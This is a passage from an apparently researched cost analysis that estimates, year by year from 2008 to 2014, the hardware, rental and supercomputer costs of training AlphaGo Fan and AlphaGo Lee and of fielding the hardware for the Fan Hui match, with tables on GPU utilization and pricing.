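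These frameworks did not always run convolutions fast. The researcher Soumith Chintala timed the public libraries and published his results, which also appear on Socket's *convnet-benchmarks* page. On a Titan Black, Theano's older convolution routine took 71 seconds on a test that Torch7 finished in 1.9. Theano was reaching about 1% of the card's peak, and it spent nearly all of the 71 seconds in the backward pass. Its developers later fixed the problem, but a team that chose Theano early and never checked its speed could have bought thirty times as many cards as it needed.

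AlexNet's designers wrote their own convolution code for the GTX 580 and released it as cuda-convnet in 2012. Each card reached about 510 GFLOP/s in training, a third of its peak and more than double the speed Cireşan and colleagues got on the same generation of cards. Most of that gain probably came from better code and from training on 128 images at a time.

That roughly matches each GPU that later trained AlphaGo. The GTX 580 had been on sale since 2010, but according to OpenAI, using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012.

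### Caffe, VGG and cuDNN

Caffe, a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, let people who had never written CUDA run fast convolutional networks by describing them in a text file. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes training the VGG image-recognition networks with a modified copy of Caffe from December 2013. Each network took two to three weeks to train on four Titan Black GPUs.

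OpenAI counts 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP for VGG and assumes 15 days of training, which gives 1.6 TFLOP/s per card, or 32% of peak. If the run took the full three weeks, the speed was 1.2 TFLOP/s, or 23%. *MatConvNet* (2014), which describes a similar toolbox for MATLAB, reports 20 images a second for a 16-layer VGG network on one Titan Black. At 96 GFLOP per image, that is 1.9 TFLOP/s, which supports the higher estimate of 1.6 TFLOP/s.

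NVIDIA released its library of neural-network routines, cuDNN, in 2014. Until then, every research group that wanted top speed had to write its own convolution code and retune it for each new generation of chips. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes how the library treats a convolution as one large matrix multiplication, a task for which NVIDIA already had very fast code. The obvious way to do this stores many copies of the input in the card's main memory. cuDNN avoids the extra storage by assembling each piece of the matrix in the chip's fast memory just before using it.

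Adding cuDNN to Caffe made training 36% faster on a K40. Chetlur and colleagues measured speeds of 23% to 35% of that card's peak, depending on the layer, and 30% to 51% of peak on the newer GTX 980.

*maxDNN* (Lavin, 2015) describes a convolution routine for the GTX 980 written in assembly language, the chip's own instructions. It reached about 95% of the chip's peak speed on layers where cuDNN reached 51% to 63%. Because NVIDIA's tools did not give him enough control over the chip, Lavin needed an assembler built by an outside programmer, Scott Gray. He tested only the forward pass but expected the same methods to work for the backward pass. A team with one very good programmer might therefore have halved its hardware budget, at least on the newest cards.

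### Small filters and small mini-batches

AlexNet's speed is useful for pricing AlphaGo only if it carries over to AlphaGo's layers, nearly all of which use 3 × 3 filters. AlexNet does much of its work with 11 × 11 and 5 × 5 filters. Chintala timed both AlexNet and the smallest VGG network, which uses only 3 × 3 filters, on a Titan X. Dividing the operations in each network by his times gives the share of peak speed:

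| Convolution code | AlexNet | VGG, smallest version |
|---|---|---|
| Caffe's own | 28% | 46% |
| Torch7's own | 27% | 44% |
| cuDNN, second release | 40% | 44% |
| cuda-convnet2 | 52% | 40% |

Three of these four libraries ran faster with small filters, and the fourth was not much slower. cuda-convnet2 is the 2014 successor to AlexNet's code. Chintala also timed the original cuda-convnet on single layers, where it reached about 41% of peak with 3 × 3 filters and 43% with 9 × 9.

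(The fastest libraries in his table appear to run the VGG network at 9 TFLOP/s, well over the Titan X's peak of 6. They use a shortcut for 3 × 3 filters, Winograd convolution, that needs fewer multiplications. Researchers only began applying it to neural networks in 2015, although the mathematics dates from around 1980, so the estimates here leave it out.)

AlphaGo's small mini-batches are a bigger worry. DeepMind trained the policy network on 16 positions at a time, while Chintala used batches of 64 or 128 images. Chetlur and colleagues found that cuda-convnet2 performed poorly on batches of 64 or fewer. cuDNN was up to 2.25 times as fast, and its advantage was at the smaller sizes. With a batch of 16, cuDNN kept 86% of its top speed.

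This looks like a weakness of particular programs, since a batch of 16 Go positions still contains plenty of parallel work. At that batch size, one of AlphaGo's middle layers multiplies a 192 × 1,728 matrix by a 1,728 × 5,776 one, which takes 1.9 billion multiply-adds. The largest matrix that Raina and colleagues used was 4,096 × 11,008, but they processed only 192 examples at a time, so the multiplication took 8.7 billion multiply-adds, only about 4.5 times as many. They reached 25% of peak on a network whose multiplications were one-seventeenth the size of AlphaGo's.

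That suggests a team in 2008 could simply have copied each layer's input into one large matrix and called the matrix multiplication routine that came with CUDA. For a mini-batch of 16, the copy takes about 40 MB, which fits easily in a GTX 280's memory. Strigl and colleagues used the same method, but their code was slow because they used small networks and processed one image at a time.

### Training on many cards at once

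Two GPUs can share the training of a network by each taking half of the examples (data parallelism) or half of the network (model parallelism). Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, explains that the halves of a split network must synchronize whenever one needs the other's output. AlexNet was split this way because it did not fit in one GPU's memory. AlphaGo's networks fit on one GPU, so they could be trained with data parallelism, which is simpler to program.

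Data parallelism within one PC could work well in 2014. VGG's training program divided each batch among four Titan Blacks, averaged the results and ran 3.75 times as fast as on one card. The MatConvNet toolbox gained less, going from 20 images a second on one card to 45 on four, a speedup of 2.25. Both programs waited for every card to finish before updating the weights, so the result was the same as on a single card.

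Fifty GPUs could not share AlphaGo's mini-batch of 16 that way. Giving each GPU its own 16 positions and averaging the gradients would have made the batch 800, which changes how the network learns and might have required a different training schedule. DeepMind avoided this by having the GPUs update the weights asynchronously through Google's DistBelief.

Google built DistBelief to run on ordinary CPUs. Educating Silicon's blog post *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* describes a 2012 Google project that scaled deep learning to 16,000 CPU cores. If each core was as fast as one in the 2008 Xeon E5450 and ran at the 17% utilization that OpenAI usually assumes for CPUs, the whole cluster performed about 65 TFLOP/s. At that speed, AlphaGo Fan's training would have taken about 15 days if the cores lost no time to communication. Google therefore probably had enough computing power for the run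 before it had any GPUs in its data centres, but few other organisations could have used 16,000 cores to train one network.

Coates and colleagues call this "scaling out" and the use of GPUs "scaling up". Their cluster of GPU servers did both, and needed its own software to pass data between servers. OpenAI found that results from 2012 to 2014 typically used only one to eight GPUs, because the infrastructure for using more was uncommon. The hardware was easier to get than the software. In 2009, Scherer and Behnke had two desktop machines with eight GPUs each, but their published program ran on one GPU, and they listed using several as future work.

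### What a team would have had to write

A team starting in 2008 would have needed at least four pieces of software:

- convolution code for the forward pass and both backward calculations
- a slower CPU version to check the GPU code against
- a program that collects updates from all the machines and sends out new weights
- a self-play program that evaluates positions from many games together

The CPU version helps catch mistakes in the GPU code, which are easy to miss. Strigl and colleagues warned that an incorrect neural network sometimes gives reasonable results. Cireşan and colleagues could not run the usual test on their GPU gradients because 32-bit arithmetic is too imprecise for it, so they trained the same network on the CPU and the GPU for several passes through the data and compared the results.

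Small groups wrote the early GPU programs. One author wrote the GPU code for the 2010 handwriting study, and two debugged it. Strigl and Kofler were students when they wrote a library for arbitrary convolutional networks. Neither group had to coordinate dozens of machines, which is probably the hardest item on the list.

The estimates below are guesses based on those examples. They exclude the Go-specific code, such as the search and the input planes, which a team would have had to write in any year.

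| Start | Software to download | Left to write | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | CUDA and its matrix library | All four pieces | 12 to 24 |
| 2010 | The same, plus Theano | All four pieces, with simpler tuning | 10 to 20 |
| 2012 | cuda-convnet, Torch7 | Links between machines, self-play, some convolution code | 6 to 12 |
| 2014 | Caffe, cuDNN | Links between machines, self-play | 3 to 6 |

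Even the longest of these is a year's work for one or two programmers. Their pay would be part of the project's cost, so tuning is worthwhile only if it saves more on hardware than it adds in salaries. On a few dozen gaming cards, a simple program that reaches 15% of peak speed may be cheaper overall than a tuned one that reaches 30%.

### Utilization by year

The cost estimates need a utilization percentage for each year. The speeds below apply these percentages to the gaming card a team would probably have bought.

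| Year | Card | Low | Middle | High | Speed at middle (GFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | GTX 280 | 5% | 15% | 30% | 93 |
| 2010 | GTX 580 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 316 |
| 2012 | GTX 680 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 618 |
| 2014 | GTX 980 | 10% | 30% | 45% | 1,380 |

For 2008, the low value matches the results of Strigl and colleagues and the 2010 handwriting study. The middle value is close to the 13% that Raina and colleagues got with many small matrices. The high value is well below their best result, to allow for the time cards spend waiting for one another.

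The high value for 2010 comes from AlexNet, although its code came out two years after the GTX 580. A team buying the card at launch would have had to write code of that quality itself. The middle value assumes that the team did somewhat better than Cireşan and colleagues, or that it matched AlexNet's code but lost about a third of the speed to small mini-batches.

The percentages for 2012 are no higher, because the new cards had twice the peak speed of their predecessors and that peak was harder to reach. cuDNN later reached only 24% of peak with 3 × 3 filters on a K40, a card of the same generation. VGG's 23% to 32% on the Titan Black is similar, and a K20 seems to have been in the same range. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016), a thesis, cites a training run on ImageNet images that took about a week on one K20. If the network needed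 as much arithmetic as AlexNet, the card reached 23% of its peak.

For 2014, the middle value starts from the 38% that cuDNN reached on a 3 × 3 layer with the GTX 980, then subtracts 14% of that speed for small batches and a little more for communication. This matches the roughly 30% that Epoch AI suggests when many GPUs work together. Caffe and cuDNN reached the high value of 45% on the all-3 × 3 VGG network, on a slightly later card. The low value is roughly what DeepMind got in 2015, so it is realistic even for a very capable team.

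In the middle case, a single card from 2014 is 15 times as fast as one from 2008. Peak speed rose 7.4 times, and better software and chips that were easier to use account for the remaining factor of two.

The same percentages apply to self-play, though they may be slightly too low there. A card can play hundreds of games at once and evaluate one position from each in a single batch, so a team could choose whatever batch size ran fastest.

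## The bill for the training run, year by year

Buying enough gaming cards, PCs and network equipment to train AlphaGo Fan in a month would have cost, in 2024 dollars, about $680,000 in 2008, $180,000 in 2010 and $39,000 in 2014. AlphaGo Lee would have cost about 24 times as much, though the multiple could be anywhere from 4 to 150. If the buyer had other work for the machines afterwards, the run would have used up only about a twentieth of the purchase price. None of these sums includes experiments or salaries.

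### From operations to dollars

Dividing the operations by the speed that a card achieves gives GPU-seconds, and a day has 86,400 of them:

$$\text{GPU-days} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 86{,}400}$$

A team that buys its machines has to decide how long the run may take, because that sets the number of cards:

$$\text{purchase cost} = \frac{\text{GPU-days}}{\text{days in the run}} \times \text{price per installed card}$$

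A team that already owns the machines pays for lost value and electricity instead:

$$\text{amortized cost} = \text{GPU-days} \times \left(\text{price per installed card} \times \frac{0.32}{365} + \text{electricity per day}\right)$$

The cost of an installed card here is its launch price plus $500 for a quarter of a $2,000 PC and $200 for network equipment. The $200 is based on 2009 InfiniBand prices, about $11,300 for 13 PCs, and is probably too high for later years.

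The electricity figure is probably too high as well. It uses the earlier allowances of 50% for cooling and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPUs draw about 75% of their rated power on average during training, and they allow only 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution.

| Year | Card | Price per installed card | Same, in 2024 dollars | Amortized cost per card per day, in 2024 dollars |
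|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | GTX 280 | $1,350 | $1,970 | $3.36 |
| 2010 | GTX 580 | $1,200 | $1,730 | $3.16 |
| 2012 | GTX 680 | $1,200 | $1,640 | $2.77 |
| 2013 | GTX 780 Ti | $1,400 | $1,880 | $3.23 |
| 2014 | GTX 980 | $1,250 | $1,660 | $2.60 |

A day on one card costs roughly the same in every year, so nearly all of the fall in the amortized cost since 2008 comes from cards doing more work per day.

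### The 2010 run, worked in full

AlexNet's designers got about 510 GFLOP/s out of each GTX 580. Suppose that a team bought the same card at its launch in November 2010 and reached 500 GFLOP/s on AlphaGo's networks:

$$\frac{8.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}}{5 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP/s}} = 1.68 \times 10^8 \text{ GPU-seconds} \approx 1{,}940 \text{ GPU-days}$$

Training on 50 of the 2010 cards would have taken 39 days. DeepMind's 50 GPUs took 29 days for the stages with published times and probably another five to ten for the self-play games. The 2010 cards would therefore have finished in almost the same time.

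The 50 cards cost $24,950 at $499 each. Thirteen PCs to hold them add $26,000, and the network adds $11,300, for a total of about $62,000 in 2010 dollars. Over 39 days the equipment loses about $2,100 of its value:

$$\$62{,}250 \times \frac{39}{365} \times 0.32 \approx \$2{,}130$$

The cards, hosts and cooling together draw about 24 kW and use 22,600 kilowatt-hours over the run, which costs another $2,260. The amortized cost is therefore about $4,400, a fourteenth of the purchase cost.

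The 500 GFLOP/s is the least certain number in this example. It is 32% of the card's peak, slightly above the high value assumed for 2010. At the middle value of 20%, the card achieves 316 GFLOP/s and the same 50 cards take 61 days. At 10%, they take four months. The purchase cost is $62,000 in all three cases, so a team willing to wait could have made up for slow software without buying more hardware.

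### AlphaGo Fan from 2008 to 2014

The next table fixes the run at 30 days and lets the number of cards vary. The first figure in each cell uses the middle utilization for that year (15% in 2008, 20% in 2010 and 2012, and 30% in 2014), and the figures in brackets use the high and low utilizations. Costs are in 2024 dollars.

| Year | GPU-days | Cards for a 30-day run | Purchase cost | Amortized cost |
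|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 10,400 (5,200 to 31,000) | 350 (170 to 1,040) | $680,000 ($340,000 to $2.0 million) | $35,000 ($18,000 to $105,000) |
| 2010 | 3,100 (2,000 to 6,200) | 103 (68 to 205) | $180,000 ($120,000 to $350,000) | $9,700 ($6,500 to $19,000) |
| 2012 | 1,600 (1,000 to 3,100) | 53 (35 to 105) | $86,000 ($57,000 to $170,000) | $4,400 ($2,900 to $8,700) |
| 2013 | 780 (610 to 1,900) | 26 (20 to 65) | $49,000 ($38,000 to $120,000) | $2,500 ($2,000 to $6,300) |
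| 2014 | 700 (470 to 2,100) | 24 (16 to 70) | $39,000 ($26,000 to $120,000) | $1,800 ($1,200 to $5,500) |

The 2013 row uses a separate utilization assumption of 25%, with a range of 10% to 32%, because VGG's training program reached 23% to 32% on the Titan Black, which has the same chip as the GTX 780 Ti. NVIDIA launched the GTX 780 Ti in November, so the row describes the end of that year.

The purchase cost fell most between 2008 and 2010, dropping almost fourfold in a little over two years. Peak speed per card rose 2.5 times, from 0.62 to 1.58 TFLOP/s at two FLOP per core per cycle, and the GTX 580 was also easier to program. Little changed between late 2013 and 2014. The GTX 980 has a slightly lower peak speed than the GTX 780 Ti, but it is cheaper, uses less power and reaches a higher utilization.

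These costs are based on training each stage once. Including a second pass and discarded self-play games would multiply every figure in the table by 1.9.

The 2008 row is close to the limit of DeepMind's training method, which discards updates more than 100 steps old and so can use only about 100 workers. With four cards to a PC and each PC counting as one worker, 350 cards make 87 workers, which is within the limit, but the 1,040 cards of the low-utilization case make 260. A team with software that slow would have had to use about 400 cards and wait 78 days, though the hardware would have cost about $800,000 instead of $2 million.

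A longer training run would have needed fewer cards and cost less. If the run could take six months, a team starting in 2008 would have needed 58 cards, costing about $114,000, and a team starting in 2010 would have needed 17, costing $30,000.

A collection of 30 million self-play Go games listed by the German library TIB gives a rough check on the self-play estimate. Four GTX 980 Ti cards take about three weeks, or 84 GPU-days, to produce that many games. The card, released in 2015, has a peak of about 5.6 TFLOP/s. At 30% utilization, the formula gives 144 GPU-days for AlphaGo Fan's 30 million games, which is too high by a factor of 1.7. A smaller network or shorter games would explain the gap, and so would a utilization of around 50%, which is plausible for a card that runs only self-play.

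### AlphaGo Lee over the same years

For AlphaGo Lee, the operation count is much more uncertain than the utilization, so the table below uses only the middle utilization. The first figure in each cell is for 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the figures in brackets are for 3 × 10^20 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Year | GPU-days | Cards for a 30-day run | Purchase cost | Amortized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 248,000 (37,000 to 1.6 million) | 8,300 (1,200 to 54,000) | $16 million ($2.4 million to $106 million) | $830,000 ($125,000 to $5.4 million) |
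| 2010 | 73,000 (11,000 to 480,000) | 2,400 (370 to 16,000) | $4.2 million ($630,000 to $27 million) | $230,000 ($35,000 to $1.5 million) |
| 2012 | 37,000 (5,600 to 240,000) | 1,250 (190 to 8,100) | $2.0 million ($310,000 to $13 million) | $104,000 ($16,000 to $670,000) |
| 2013 | 19,000 (2,800 to 120,000) | 620 (93 to 4,000) | $1.2 million ($175,000 to $7.6 million) | $60,000 ($9,000 to $390,000) |
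| 2014 | 17,000 (2,500 to 110,000) | 560 (84 to 3,600) | $930,000 ($140,000 to $6.0 million) | $44,000 ($6,500 to $280,000) |

Uncertainty in utilization widens the range for the 2012 purchase cost further, to between about $200,000 and $27 million. A range that wide is hard to call an estimate, but nobody outside DeepMind seems able to narrow it much. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, compares the training computation of AlphaGo Zero with that of its successor AlphaZero, but leaves out AlphaGo Lee because there is not enough information.

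AlphaGo Lee's self-play games probably ran on TPUs, which then used 8-bit integer arithmetic. The GPUs of 2008 to 2014 had no fast 8-bit mode, so the table prices every operation as a 32-bit one. The operation count needs no conversion. Our World in Data, which publishes figures on training computation, also counts operations the same way regardless of precision.

For the early years, a 30-day run of AlphaGo Lee is only a unit for comparing costs. Self-play can be spread over any number of cards, but learning cannot, and learning accounts for about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP of the middle estimate. If at most 400 cards in 100 PCs can usefully update one network, learning alone takes 112 days on GTX 280s, 33 days on GTX 580s and about 8 days on GTX 980s.

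So the early teams would have had to take several months, as DeepMind did, and their purchase costs would have been lower than in the table. Under the middle estimate, a six-month run would have required 1,400 cards and $2.7 million in 2008, 410 cards and $700,000 in 2010, and 210 cards and $340,000 in 2012.

The table leaves out the cost of the building that a large cluster needs. The 2,400 cards in the 2010 row, with their hosts and cooling, would draw about 1.2 MW, far more than an ordinary office or laboratory can supply.

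### Renting GPUs from Amazon

Amazon began renting out GPU machines in November 2010. The first, called cg1.4xlarge, had two Tesla M2050 cards, a version of the C2050 for servers, and cost $2.10 an hour. Each card has a peak of 1.03 TFLOP/s. At 20% utilization, AlphaGo Fan's training takes 113,000 GPU-hours:

$$113{,}000 \times \frac{\$2.10}{2} \approx \$119{,}000$$

That is in 2010 dollars. To finish in a month, the team would have needed 79 machines at once.

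The successor, g2.2xlarge, arrived in November 2013 at $0.65 an hour. It had one GPU of the same generation as the GTX 680, with a peak of about 2.4 TFLOP/s, so the rental price of a FLOP fell by a factor of 3.8 in three years, not counting improvements in software. The table lists the rental cost of the training runs in 2024 dollars, at 20% utilization for the first machine and 25% for the second.

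| Machine | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee, low | AlphaGo Lee, middle | AlphaGo Lee, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cg1.4xlarge, November 2010 | $170,000 | $610,000 | $4.1 million | $26 million |
| g2.2xlarge, November 2013 | $34,000 | $120,000 | $810,000 | $5.3 million |

AlphaGo Fan's training bill ranges from $114,000 to $340,000 on the first machine and from $27,000 to $85,000 on the second, depending on whether we use the low or high utilization value.

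In 2010, renting for a month cost about as much as buying gaming PCs, $119,000 against $123,000 in that year's dollars. A team willing to assemble a hundred cards would therefore have owned them at the end of the month for about the price of the rental. Renting required no space, wiring or resale, and by late 2013 it was also cheaper, at about $25,000 against $36,000.

Rental cost is about twice amortized cost in Cottier and colleagues' data, but it would be 18 times amortized cost for AlphaGo Fan in 2010. Amazon's use of the more expensive Tesla cards accounts for a factor of nearly four. The remaining factor of four or five covers Amazon's profit, its buildings and staff, and the hours when nobody rented the machine.

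(The amortized cost has a hidden assumption here, which is that the owner keeps the cards busy all year. Cards that stand idle half the time lose value at the same rate, so each useful hour costs more.)

### The same run on the Titan supercomputer

In 2012, the United States government's Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had 18,688 Tesla K20X cards. It could have done the arithmetic for training AlphaGo Fan in a few hours.

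MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a 2026 blog post from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a method for pricing time on it. The post asks what a present-day language model would have cost on the computers of the past, and it uses Titan as the example for 2012. It spreads the $97 million price over seven years and adds 8,200 kW of power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour:

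$$\frac{\$97 \text{ million}}{7 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}} + 8{,}200 \times \$0.06 \approx \$1{,}580 + \$490 = \$2{,}070 \text{ an hour}$$

MIT FutureTech takes a peak speed of 27 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Titan and assumes 25% utilization, which gives a useful speed of 6.75 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The only support the post gives for the 25% is that two language models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, rated it historically reasonable, but it is within the 10% to 30% range assumed for gaming cards in 2012.

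| Training run | Time on all of Titan | Cost in 2012 dollars | Cost in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3.5 hours | $7,200 | $9,800 |
| AlphaGo Lee, low | 12 hours | $26,000 | $35,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee, middle | 3.4 days | $170,000 | $230,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee, high | 22 days | $1.1 million | $1.5 million |

MIT FutureTech estimates that, at the same hourly price, training a current model with 10^26 FLOP would cost $12 billion in today's dollars, far more than even the high estimate for AlphaGo Lee.

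The times in the table may be too long because they are based on Titan's peak of 27 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is for 64-bit arithmetic, the standard for supercomputers. Neural networks of the period were trained in 32-bit arithmetic, at which Titan's cards together had a peak of about 74 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 20% of that peak, AlphaGo Fan's operations would take about an hour and a half and cost $3,300.

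No team could have run AlphaGo's training that way, however, because the learning stages do not split into 18,688 parts. The supervised stage makes 340 million updates to one set of weights, each based on 16 positions. If every card computed its own updates, more than 18,000 other updates would arrive while it worked on one, and DeepMind's rule would discard nearly every update. If the cards shared each mini-batch instead, most of them would have no position to work on. Finishing the stage in two hours would also require sending about 50,000 updates a second, or nearly 800 GB/s, to the machines that hold the weights.

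Larger mini-batches would help up to a point by letting more cards work on the same update. In 2017, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero on mini-batches of 2,048 positions, spread over just 64 GPUs.

Epoch AI's data on the largest training runs of each period show the same pattern. An image-recognition network used 4 processors in 2011. A language network at Google used 180 in 2013, and the automated network-design project that DeepMind's parent company published in 2016 used 800. AlphaZero used 5,064 in 2017, but only 64 of those trained the network, while the other 5,000 played games.

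The learning for AlphaGo Fan would have taken about 14 days on 64 of Titan's cards at 20% utilization. The 30 million self-play games would have taken 24 minutes on the whole machine. The cost would hardly have changed, as long as other scientists used the remaining 18,624 cards during those two weeks.

### Checking against Epoch AI's study of training costs

The closest published comparison is Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which estimates the cost of the final training run for 124 systems. Its method is similar to the amortized cost calculation above, except that it assumes 35% utilization for every system, writes off the hardware over two years of continuous use, and counts only the price of the processors.

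AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero all set cost records in the study, but only AlphaGo Zero has a dollar figure, $1.5 million. Its record stood for about four years, until large language models broke it in 2021 and 2022.

The cost of the earlier versions can be estimated from AlphaGo Zero's. Its training took 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP and cost $1.5 million, so a dollar bought 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP in October 2017. According to the study's price trend, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP in early 2016. Dividing Epoch AI's operation counts by the 2016 figure gives about $2,800 for AlphaGo Fan and $14,000 for AlphaGo Lee, or $3,300 and $17,000 in 2024 dollars.

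In the tables above, the amortized costs for 2014 are $1,800 for AlphaGo Fan and $44,000 for AlphaGo Lee. The AlphaGo Fan cost is lower than Epoch AI's because it is based on an operation count 4.5 times lower. The AlphaGo Lee cost is 2.6 times higher than Epoch AI's, even though the operation counts are nearly equal, mainly because it includes the PC, the network and the electricity.

Applying Epoch AI's formula to the GTX 580 shows where the methods part ways:

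$$\frac{8.4 \times 10^{19}}{3.2 \times 10^9 \times 0.35 \times 6.3 \times 10^7} \approx \$1{,}200$$

The denominator is the product of the card's peak FLOP/s per dollar, the utilization, and the number of seconds in two years. The table's figure for 2010 converts to $6,800 in 2010 dollars. Lowering utilization from 35% to 20% multiplies the cost by 1.75. Including the PC and network multiplies it by 2.4, and including electricity multiplies it by 2.1. Slower depreciation then reduces the total by about a third.

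Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million, but says this is probably too low. An outside estimate based on TPU rental prices came to $35 million, 23 times as much. The same number appears in a 2017 *Wired* article as the cost of the hardware that trained AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI concludes that the real cost was at least half of the $35 million.

That conclusion may not apply to AlphaGo Fan. Epoch AI's study describes all the AlphaGo systems as trained on TPUs, but DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan's networks on 50 GPUs, which had a market price. The concern is more serious for AlphaGo Lee, because Google had to design and build the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each TPU cost Google about $5,000, roughly the price of a Tesla K80.

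### Which inputs change the bill most

The table ranks the inputs by the ratio between the highest and lowest bill they produce when everything else stays at its middle value.

| Input | Range | Highest bill divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count for AlphaGo Lee | 3 × 10^20 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 43 |
| How the team pays | Amortized cost, or purchase for one month's use | about 20 |
| Hardware year | 2008 to 2014 | about 18 |
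| Type of card | Gaming or Tesla | 5 to 7 |
| Utilization | Low to high in the same year | 3 to 6 |
| Operation count for AlphaGo Fan | One pass, or two passes with discarded games | 1.9 |

The cost of training AlphaGo Fan depends almost entirely on when the team bought its hardware and what it did with the machines afterwards. The operation count matters more for AlphaGo Lee, where the difference between two defensible guesses about DeepMind's self-play changes the cost more than six years of progress in GPUs did.

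*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* estimates that AlphaZero, about a year after AlphaGo Zero, needed one-eighth as much computation to reach the same level. A team with a better training method than AlphaGo Lee's could have cut its bill by a similar factor on the same hardware.

The estimated bill is 18 times higher in 2008 than in 2014 because the price of peak speed fell ninefold, in 2024 dollars and with hosts and network included, and the middle estimate of utilization doubled from 15% to 30%. The change in utilization is less certain. Raina and colleagues reached 42% of the GTX 280's peak on their largest network. If a team in 2008 had written code that good, its bill would have been about $240,000 instead of $680,000, or about 6 times the 2014 bill.

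The purchase price is so much higher than the amortized cost only because the run is so short. Over 30 days a machine loses less than 3% of its value, but the buyer pays the full price on the first day. The gap narrows as the run gets longer, and reselling the cards narrows it further. A team that bought 103 GTX 580s for $180,000 and sold the whole cluster a month later at half price would have spent about $90,000 plus electricity, still nine times the amortized cost.

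These ranges are wider than experts' ranges for recent systems. Cottier and colleagues put their purchase costs within a factor of two for models trained on GPUs, and their amortized costs between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate. The researchers usually know which chip the developer used, and often how many. For AlphaGo Fan, the uncertainty is about a factor of three in either direction for a given year and way of paying.

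Utilization ranks low in the table, but it is the only input a team with a given budget could have improved by its own work. Raising it from 10% to 30% in 2010 would have saved about $240,000 on the cards for a one-month run of AlphaGo Fan. For AlphaGo Lee, the middle estimate of the saving is $5.6 million, enough to pay several good programmers for years.

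## The machines needed to play the match

Hardware equivalent to the 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs that played Fan Hui would have cost, in 2024 dollars, about $2.4 million in 2008, $820,000 in 2010 and $520,000 in 2012. Each figure is several times the price that year of the hardware for a month-long training run. But AlphaGo came close to Fan Hui's rating on a single machine with eight GPUs, and the equivalent of that machine would have cost about $36,000 in 2010.

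### What the CPUs and GPUs did

One master machine held the whole search tree and selected the next line of play to examine. It sent each new position to CPUs, which played the rollouts at about 1,000 a second per thread from an empty board, and to GPUs, which ran the two networks. Silver and colleagues had the GPUs evaluate one position at a time, which took 4.8 milliseconds for the policy network, to avoid the delay of filling a batch. The search continued using rough move probabilities from a simple pattern-based move selector until the policy network's were ready.

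It is unclear what DeepMind meant by a "CPU". *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, takes the 48 CPUs of the single-machine version to be 48 processor cores. That seems right, since 48 separate chips would not fit in any ordinary server. The prices below are based on the number of cores.

AlphaGo needed both rollouts and its value network to play at full strength. On the single machine, the full program was rated 2,890 Elo. Its rating fell to 2,177 without rollouts and to 2,416 without the value network, even though DeepMind then gave all eight GPUs to the policy network.

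### How much strength each GPU added

Elo is a rating scale on which the difference *d* between two players predicts how often the higher-rated one wins:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 230 Elo points above an opponent is expected to win 79% of games. Silver and colleagues print the rating formula with *e* in place of 10, but their 79% figure fits only the version with 10. They anchored the scale to Fan Hui's published rating of 2,908.

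The last column applies the formula to DeepMind's scaling tests, in which each version had two seconds a move.

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Predicted wins against Fan Hui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 27% |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 42% |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 47% |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 54% |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 73% |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 79% |
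| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 82% |

The second GPU added 557 Elo points, and the two-GPU version won 95% of its games against the one-GPU version. Nobody has explained the jump. Perhaps a single GPU shared between two networks fell too far behind the search to be useful. Returns dropped quickly after that. Going from 8 GPUs to 176 added 250 points, for which the Elo formula predicts an 81% win rate (the measured rate was 77%). Another 104 GPUs added 28 points, and that version won 53% of its games against the 176-GPU version, which is within the margin of error of no improvement.

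AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui, five of which were informal and played at a faster pace. This doesn't independently confirm the 79%, because Silver and colleagues included those ten games when they calculated the ratings.

### Replacing the 176 GPUs with older cards

Each of DeepMind's GPUs reached about 580 GFLOP/s on the policy network, so the 176 used in the match together did about 103 TFLOP/s of useful work. Training AlphaGo Fan in 30 days takes only 32 TFLOP/s, so the match needed about three times as many cards as the training run, whichever year's cards are used.

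The table uses the middle utilization for each year and the price of an installed card. It adds one ordinary quad-core PC for every four CPUs, at an assumed $600 each. Costs are in 2024 dollars. The brackets show the number of cards at the high and low utilizations.

| Year | Card | Cards to replace 8 GPUs | Cost with CPUs | Cards to replace 176 GPUs | Cost with CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | GTX 280 | 50 | $109,000 | 1,100 (550 to 3,300) | $2.4 million |
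| 2010 | GTX 580 | 15 | $36,000 | 325 (220 to 650) | $820,000 |
| 2012 | GTX 680 | 8 | $23,000 | 170 (110 to 330) | $520,000 |
| 2014 | GTX 980 | 4 | $16,000 | 75 (50 to 220) | $360,000 |

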